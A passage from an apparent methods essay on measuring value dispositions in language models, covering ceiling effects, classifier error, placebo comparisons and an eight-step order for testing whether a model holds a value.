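Universalism and conformity both rose by little more than 10 points, but for different reasons. Universalism was already common and had little room to rise, while conformity was uncommon and the instruction did little to change that. Someone who saw only the two small shifts would wrongly conclude that the model was already disposed toward both values.

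Even the high figure for universalism is only partly due to the model, because the classifier had found that value in 598 of the dialogues before the model replied. In the other 402, the model added universalism 59% of the time without being told to, compared with 31% for conformity in the dialogues that lacked conformity. These rates are better evidence of a tilt toward universalism, although the classifier was right about universalism only 58% of the time on its own test data.

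A measure can also reach its ceiling and miss any further change in the model. In the study of value conflicts, security ranked first for GPT-5.2 before the researchers mentioned it, and it stayed first when they told the model to put security above everything. A rank can't rise above first, so the unchanged rank doesn't show whether the instruction strengthened the model's preference. Security's initial rank is the evidence that GPT-5.2 favours it in these conflicts.

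The task may also already require what the value prompt encourages, as with the enhancement statement's advice to raise the score. That statement's small pooled effect therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 values achievement or power by default.

Prompting a model against a value reveals more than prompting it towards that value, because a score near its maximum has more room to fall than to rise. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also invited the ten models to criticise each value and rated the responses from −2 (critical) to +2 (supportive). Universalism averaged +0.79 and self-direction +0.57, and neither was negative in any model. Security averaged +0.03 and was negative in half of them.

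A high rank doesn't guarantee that a value is stable either. *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that stimulation ranked first in most of the closed models, yet was among the three values that shifted most when the context changed. Universalism and benevolence hardly shifted. Strength and stability are therefore separate properties, and a claim that a model "holds" a value should specify which one the researcher measured.

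### An order for the tests

The order below puts the default first, because a researcher who starts with value prompts may mistake their effects for the model's own habits.

1. **Fix the task and the claim.** Choose a task with a neutral score, decide which wordings, tasks and models the claim will cover, and record the methods that the model uses as well as its scores. If the task requires a choice between people's interests, the results are about how the model fills gaps in a request.

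2. **Measure the default.** Run the task many times with no value text, keep the model's usual system prompt, and compare the results with an outside standard. A consistent tilt is already evidence of a default lean on this task. If there is no tilt, a later shift can still show an association.

3. **Check that the value prompts take hold.** Use a separate task on which the value should affect what the model does. If the prompt fails there, a lack of change on the neutral task supports no conclusion about the value.

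4. **Compare the value prompts with about twenty placebos.** If their scores fall within the placebos' range, the most one can say is that the model may be sensitive to added text. If the placebos themselves lower accuracy, that sensitivity is a defect, whatever the value prompts do.

5. **Compare several wordings of a value with several of its opposite.** If both values move the results in the same direction and by the same amount, the likely cause is something common to all value prompts, such as a general tendency to comply. If they differ consistently, the content of the texts matters. The fish results from Liang and colleagues reach this point, although with only one placebo.

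6. **Separate the value from the advice.** Test one prompt that only names or defines the value and another that gives only the working advice. If only the advice has an effect, the model is following instructions. If the value alone has the same kind of effect, the model has a learned association between that value and a way of working.

7. **Repeat the test with new wordings, tasks and models.** An association that persists is a conditional disposition, and one can claim it for the range tested. If it persists in only one model, the claim should name that model.

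8. **Return to the default.** Look for the tilt from step 2 again after changing the surroundings, such as the loop in which a coding agent works. Then check whether the shifts around the placebo average are unequal in the direction that the tilt predicts, with enough room on the scale both ways. If both results agree, one can say that the model has a default lean over that range. Calling the lean a bias also requires showing that it makes answers worse by the outside standard, or that it treats equivalent cases differently.
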